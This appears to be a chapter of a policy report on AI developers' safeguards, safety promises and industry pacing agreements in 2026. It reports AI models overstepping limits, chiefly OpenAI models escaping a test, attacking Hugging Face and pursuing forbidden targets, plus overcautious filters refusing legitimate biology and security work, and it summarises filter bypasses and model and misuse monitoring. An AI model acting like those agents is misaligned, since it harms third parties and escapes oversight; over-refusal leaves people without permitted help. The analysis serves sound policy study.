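A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and intervenes when an exchange looks dangerous. Anthropic introduced its first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), training it on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor, acknowledges that these drawbacks limited the use of the first system.

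The first version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss a danger that was visible only when the two were read together. A classifier that read both cut successful attacks by more than half, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then put a check that needs much less computing in front of it. This check reads patterns in numbers the model already computes while writing an answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. Because it flags exchanges for a second look instead of refusing them, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. The combined system adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Attackers hired to break it made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

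Those low figures apply to filters for a narrow set of topics, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Filtering hacking and biology more broadly disrupts far more legitimate work, because much of that work looks like preparation for an attack. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with broad filters, and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted. When a filter in Fable 5 fires, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Companies that connected their own software to Fable 5 got no answer when a filter fired unless they had set up the switch to the weaker model.

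Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology filters broad, and at first they blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this over waiting for a more precise filter, which would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of refusals. The August update cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the protection as strong as before.

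Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their scores measures how much ability customers lose to the filters. For version 5.1, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), found a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work unrelated to hacking. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of 0.7 points on a related test of scientific work, with scores of 74.6% with the filters and 75.3% without them. The two tests differ, so better filters may explain only part of the smaller gap.

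Anthropic has lost goodwill because its models wrongly refuse some requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these refusals. Wrong refusals can also leave victims without help. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

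A developer can also lose money when a filter lets something through. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past its filters and imposed export controls on the model. The controls barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so on 12 June it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company still trained a stricter filter, which flags more harmless coding requests. It had lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model over a failure that, as far as is known, harmed nobody, and the risk of such losses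 gives developers a commercial reason to block too much.

### Restricted release and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few vetted organisations and widening access as its safeguards improve. This staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The advantage lasts only until another developer catches up, and it depends on careful vetting and on keeping the weights secret.

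Anthropic took this course on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The company gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more organisations. The public got a model of this class when Fable 5 came out, nine weeks after the first announcement.

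Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The $100 million equals about 0.6% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, and the free use cost Anthropic less than that to provide because the figure is at customer prices. The lost sales are harder to estimate, but they were smaller than nine weeks of unrestricted demand would suggest. Even in June, the company was short of computing power and had to ration Fable 5 among its subscribers, so it probably could not have served everyone in April. Participants could also buy further use at 2.5 times the later price of Fable 5.

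Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version. Fortune (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure but doesn't prove that it influenced the release. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such a model widely once its filters were strong enough, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on them.

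### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons that are hard to separate. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks to secure its research systems. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it stopped any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

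OpenAI has not said how much this cost. It went on selling its older models, so it lost only the extra sales that Astra would have brought in those weeks. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, although it regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI warned ordinary users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

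The episode shows that a developer will accept a delay of some weeks, but OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, so it is hard to know whether the test results alone would have been enough. OpenAI's decision at the end of September to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is somewhat better evidence. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company did so because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The first Astra had done well on tests of exactly that, so a good result for one version evidently does not carry over to the next. In simulations of the task that had led to the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and the first Astra never did.

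### Monitoring for misuse

Monitoring looks at a longer record than filters, which judge an exchange while it happens. It is often done afterwards and can catch a user who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use at Anthropic. After each answer, the model receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model names any harm it sees and gives a score that helps staff decide what to read first. This takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation.

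The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. It wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful. The method would flag 7,800 of them, along with about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The scores are essential because no company could have people read a million conversations.

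Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, so a rival that promised to store nothing would have an easier time making sales. By default, Anthropic stores conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those held through other companies' cloud services. Some business customers already had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing, so it is developing a system that runs the checks on data in those customers' own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers can keep their old terms for Mythos 5.2.

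Developers must monitor their own models as well as their customers. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Its new system tracks a model's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning, and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The figure for Anthropic's filters is 1%, mostly because a filter that looks for a few forbidden subjects has much less to process than a system that follows a long series of actions.

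### Marking machine-made content

A developer can add a hidden mark to whatever its system produces, so that software can later recognise a faked photograph or an automatically written article. In text, the mark can be a faint statistical pattern. Where several words would work equally well, the system uses a secret key to choose among them, and anyone with the key can test for the pattern.

The European Union has required new AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Marking appears to do little harm to quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject the claim that it makes AI writing worse.

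Marking AI-generated content also has limited benefits. According to Android Authority, Anthropic's mark is unreliable in short texts and weaker in factual passages, which allow less choice of words. It can't show that a person wrote a text or that another company's model did. Ball adds that most people who come across marked content can't read the mark. Marks help against deception, but a sexual image of a classmate harms that person even if everyone knows AI made it.

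### Open weights and companies that build on a model

Filters, monitoring and restricted access depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Once the weights are public, people who run the model on their own machines decide whether to use any filter, keep any record or apply any mark. The developer cannot repair a fault in copies that people already have. Only safeguards built into the model itself remain in those copies, and cheap retraining can undo the model's training to refuse. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, so Moonshot's choice of safeguard suits an open-weight model, although a determined user can still train the model further on the missing material.

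Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when the filtered models refused its requests. But they can make other developers' filters less useful, because a filter prevents little harm if it blocks only what a freely available model will do. Anthropic, for example, found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could produce the same attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

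A developer that keeps its weights private has much more power over deployers than one that publishes them. It can write conditions into its contracts, require proof of identity for dangerous uses, and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Anthropic requires security firms and biologists to apply for Mythos access, and OpenAI supplies outside testers with recommended security controls for risky work. A developer can also sell a dangerous ability inside a narrower product. Anthropic's large business customers need no special vetting to use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. The publisher of an open-weight model can put similar conditions in a licence, but has to discover a breach and go to court to enforce them.

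### Which safeguards a firm would adopt alone

In the worked example, whether a safeguard is worth adopting depends on the kind of cost it imposes on the firm. A safeguard that costs 10 and takes no time is worthwhile once the firm bears a sixth of the harm the safeguard prevents, while one that has no direct cost but gives a rival 30 in sales is worthwhile only if the firm bears more than half.

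| Safeguard | What a developer gains by adopting it alone | What it may lose to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Keeps its most valuable asset | Research time |
| Narrow, cheap filters | Less risk of scandal | Very little |
| Monitoring its own models | Products that stay on task | Computing power |
| Monitoring customers | Detects copying and abuse | Customers who want nothing stored |
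| Testing for dangerous abilities | Early warning of faults | Time, and more if the result is bad |
| Broad filters | Safer access to a wide market | Customers in security and biology |
| Removing training data | Little | A skill that customers pay for |
| Restricted or delayed release | Reputation | Early sales |
| Marking content | Little | Customers who prefer unmarked work |

The first three safeguards make commercial sense, although OpenAI employees' warnings about security show that a firm in a hurry may neglect even those. Monitoring customers benefits the firm when it stops rivals from copying the model, but the benefit to the firm is less clear when monitoring protects strangers. Removing training data, delaying a release and marking content mainly benefit other people, so a firm that expects its rivals to skip them has little reason to go first. The same is true of tests for dangerous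 abilities whenever a bad result would stay secret.

Whether broad filters are profitable depends on the alternative. They let Anthropic sell a model that it would otherwise have kept from the public, so they were profitable compared with not releasing it. But they lost Anthropic customers compared with selling the same model unfiltered. The export controls of June 2026 suggest that the US government may not allow American developers to sell such a model without filters. Developers outside the government's reach, or those that publish their weights, can still offer one unfiltered.

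## Company promises and how they hold up

A developer that expects its rivals to skip a safeguard has little reason to adopt it first. It can try to change those expectations by publicly promising to be careful and urging its rivals to do the same. Many of the rules frontier developers now follow began as such promises, and California, New York and the European Union have since made some of them law.

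### How a promise could change a company's choice

If a company has promised a month of testing, employees, customers and journalists can recognise skipping it as a breach rather than just a business decision. The promise also constrains managers, because anyone who wants to launch without a promised safeguard must first argue that the company should break its word. Rivals who believe the promise may slow down too, since they hurry partly out of fear that others will.

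How well this works depends on how much a firm loses by breaking its promise. In the worked example with λ at 0.25, a firm earns 25 more by being hasty, so a promise keeps it careful only if the loss of reputation from breaking it would exceed 25. If outsiders notice only one breach in five, the loss from a detected breach must exceed 125, as with fines, and that is more than the whole market is worth. The firm can also rewrite the promise before breaking it, so the promise won't restrain the firm if it would lose less by rewriting than it would gain by being hasty. If the bad publicity from a rewrite loses it 10, the firm will rewrite, hurry and come out 15 ahead.

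In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes another way for good practice to spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the employers they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those employers nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which the story makes look good. Amodei also concedes that a company has more power to raise other companies' standards when it leads the industry, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

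The evidence that promises bind managers is somewhat better. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credits its promise with pushing it to build the classifiers that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. The company had committed to a standard it could not meet without them. Keeping the promise cost the company money, because the first version of the classifiers was expensive to run.

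### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Few of the commitments included a number or a date, and several applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

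OpenAI did attach a number to a separate promise that month, saying it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team doing this work, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. A number makes a breach easier to prove, but only for someone who can see how the company uses its computers. The public learned of this breach from people who knew the team's work.

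At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In these documents, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found that four more companies had joined by December 2025 and that twelve had published a framework.

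METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set none for development, although all four had agreed in Seoul to stop if they could not control the risks. Every framework explained how the company would update it.

### How one framework works

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, and sets two ability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the thresholds for biology. A model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or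 if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI then runs tests meant to bring out its models' full abilities. If a model is rated High, the company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If a model is rated Critical, the company must do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

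OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and decides what to do. Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" give its leaders considerable discretion. OpenAI also chooses which models to cover, which allowed it to release GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report. The thresholds can still affect its decisions. The framework required the stricter security rules that delayed work on Astra, although the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to adopt them.

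Honest managers can also struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided against them on the same evidence without breaking its policy.

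### What happens if a rival ignores the rules

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The reasoning is that the rival's release has already made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's safeguards now prevent less harm. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

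These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standard, but one careless developer could still lower the standard for every company with a similar clause. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met. The requirement to announce a change is the most useful condition, because rivals and critics can at least dispute a change they know about.

The worked example shows how such a clause affects incentives. Suppose λ is 0.25 and breaking a promise to be careful costs a firm 30. The table gives the firm's profit under an unconditional promise and under one that lapses when the rival is hasty.

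| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 40 | 10 |
| Firm is hasty, having promised nothing | 65 | 35 |
| Firm is hasty, despite an unconditional promise | 35 | 5 |
| Firm is hasty, with a promise that lapses | 35 | 35 |

A firm with an unconditional promise is careful whatever its rival does. If the rival hurries, the firm earns 10 instead of the 35 it could have earned without the promise. A firm whose promise lapses is careful only if it expects its rival to be careful. If both firms make promises that lapse, both being careful is stable, but so is both hurrying, so the outcome depends on trust. That is better than having no promises, when both would hurry. But a promise that lapses does not restrain a firm whose rival has made no promise.

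### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with an unconditional promise. The company published it in September 2023, before the other leading developers had comparable frameworks. The original text required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

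Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does promise to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

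Anthropic's advice to the industry is much stricter than its own plans, most clearly for a model that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of such a model and to send policy recommendations to governments. It advises the industry to ensure that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the filters or steal the weights, which would probably require security close to the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

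Anthropic's main reason is the collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements of Anthropic's old policy. It cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped governments would act once models reached its thresholds, but governments moved more slowly than it expected.

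Critics objected that an unconditional promise is valuable because it doesn't depend on what others do. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the move to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also gave the company credit for saying so openly rather than quietly breaking the commitment later.

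The critics are right that a company can keep a promise to pause even if a safeguard is impossible to build, though pausing is expensive. Whether Anthropic was right to drop its promise depends on how much one company's restraint achieves. In the worked example, a careful firm with a hasty rival loses 25 and prevents harm of 60. That supports the critics, but the example assumes that each release does separate damage. If a rival would soon cause the same catastrophe anyway, a pause would prevent much less harm, and the company would lose its influence over what happened next. When Anthropic changed its promise, no developer had yet paused alone while its rivals continued, so neither view had been tested.

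Anthropic can still choose to delay a model, as it did in November 2026, when it postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay in January. Rivals can't rely on such choices as much as on a rule, because they can't know in advance what Anthropic will decide.

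### How often the promises change

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Some revision is unavoidable when the technology changes from month to month, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show each change to recent versions. But it has also changed the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new ones for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps design new weapons. When a company revises a threshold that its models are approaching, it may be correcting a bad definition or avoiding an inconvenient one, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

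Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it grades itself. One goal, with a target date of January 2027, was to build an internal method of tricking its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Unlike many company promises, this goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but the company set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

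### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

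These scores measure what companies disclose, which is only part of keeping a promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so one that scores zero may still have strong protection. A high score doesn't guarantee strong protection either. A year after OpenAI ranked first, the New York Times reported that its executives had put release dates ahead of employees' security concerns. The study best supports the conclusion that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word, and companies are under little pressure to keep promises that nobody can check.

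In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. A developer can therefore keep every promise in its framework and still fall well short of what those industries expect. AI is a young technology, and other industries developed their standards over decades. That probably helps explain the low scores, but it doesn't explain the fourfold gap between the best and worst frameworks.

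Clear promises at least help people to complain. When Google was late with the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, critics could point to what the company had agreed to in Seoul. In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking that agreement. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

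The most recent joint promise came from a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, whose chips most developers use. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

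The text fills one page, with the signatures on another, and bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control and audit:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
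| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes problems |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord creates no new legal requirements.

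The layers improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect. Someone outside the company must look at the controls, and directors who are not employees must hear the result. In the OpenAI case, two employees took their warnings to executives responsible for the release date. With a working board committee, such warnings might have reached people with less at stake in the schedule.

The auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with modest aims could pass. Unlike the Seoul commitments two years earlier, the layers set no ability thresholds and do not require a company to stop if it finds a danger it cannot control. They also set no deadlines and do not require the company to publish the auditor's findings. Rivals would therefore struggle to learn whether a signatory had kept its word, so the Accord does little to ease the pressure to race.

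The White House also announced no penalties or other way of enforcing the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. According to Basu, Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

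The US government might still penalize a company that ignored the Accord. It had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, so the signatories knew that it could hurt them quickly. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies whose public promises deceive consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy policies. Duball points out, however, that Trump left the Commission off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. These threats are real but hard to predict, and a penalty that depends on officials' discretion gives a company as much reason to stay on good terms with them as to improve its controls.

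### What boards and trusts can do against investors

Whether a company keeps an expensive promise depends partly on who can dismiss its managers. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do this and no duty to make money for investors. Within days, almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors left. The episode shows that legal control gives a board little power if employees and investors can go elsewhere. It doesn't prove that a safety-minded board must always lose, because this board had given little explanation for its decision, which made it harder to defend.

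In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a form Anthropic also uses. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained terms requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Under these terms, a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release. The terms are stronger than an ordinary company promise because public officials can enforce them. Their main weakness is that the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

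Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust can elect some of Anthropic's directors, and was eventually to elect a majority. It could use that power to replace directors who neglected safety. However, as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

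Public benefit status mostly protects directors from being sued for caring about something other than profit. Under Delaware law, courts will generally accept how directors balance the interests of shareholders and the public if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and have not acted in a way that no sensible person would approve. A board therefore has a good defence if shareholders sue over revenue lost by delaying a model for safety, and it has the same defence if it releases a model in a hurry.

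Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the status gives no rights to members of the public, such as the classmate in the faked picture. Shareholders in a private company need at least 2% of the shares to sue. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus sets out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $40 billion, so a listing would let far smaller investors sue, including any who bought shares to press for safety. But investors who want faster growth can buy shares too, and there are probably many more of them.

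Selling shares to the public would also make broken promises riskier, because investors can sue over false statements that led them to buy. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which informs investors but also makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told. Public trading also adds pressure against delays, because investors' reactions can move the share price within hours, and employees who own shares lose money if it falls. OpenAI has postponed its own sale, which removes this source of pressure for a while, but its private investors will also expect a return.

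None of these arrangements covers the cost of a delay. Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised cloud companies whether or not it releases a model on time, and it would still owe that money if the trust replaced every director it has the power to elect.

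## Agreements to slow down, among companies and among countries

An agreement to slow down is meant to protect careful developers from being overtaken, because each firm slows down only if the others do. Since September 2026, most proposals have been for pacing, which would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

In the worked example with λ at 0.25, two firms that agree to be careful earn 40 each, instead of the 35 they earn when both hurry. Either could still earn 65 by secretly hurrying while the other is careful. Suppose they face this choice repeatedly, and a firm that catches its rival cheating hurries from then on. The cheating firm gains 25 once and loses 5 in every later round, so five later rounds cancel the gain.

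A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating. If that is a month, cheating stops being profitable after about half a year. If it is a year, the threat of punishment works only on a firm that cares about its profits five years from now, which is a long time in this industry. If a firm could win the whole contest by cheating for one round, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

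### What the firms would have to agree on

Companies that agree to slow down need a common measure of progress. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

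Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that any developer can compute, but scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and nobody has trained on it. Perplexity also mainly reflects the early stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, so it can miss gains from later training on particular tasks. Like limits on training computing, it can also miss gains from extra computing when the model answers.

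OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is closer to the danger, though harder to express as a number. Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a more complete scheme, developed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met safety thresholds set in advance. A scheme like this specifies when each firm's pause starts and ends, which an appeal to slow down does not. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking developers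 to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer paused.

Penalties are harder to arrange. Companies would normally put them in a contract and sue a rival that broke it, but a contract to slow down may well be illegal in the United States, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

### The calls of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. That month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according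 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* (2026).

Four days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in the Hugging Face attack a group of AI agents had pursued targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were no better aligned could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

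Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models show plenty of this behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, because rivals cannot rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can verify it.
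2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that support came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of their posts set a speed or a date. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him.

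When asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

### What the companies did next

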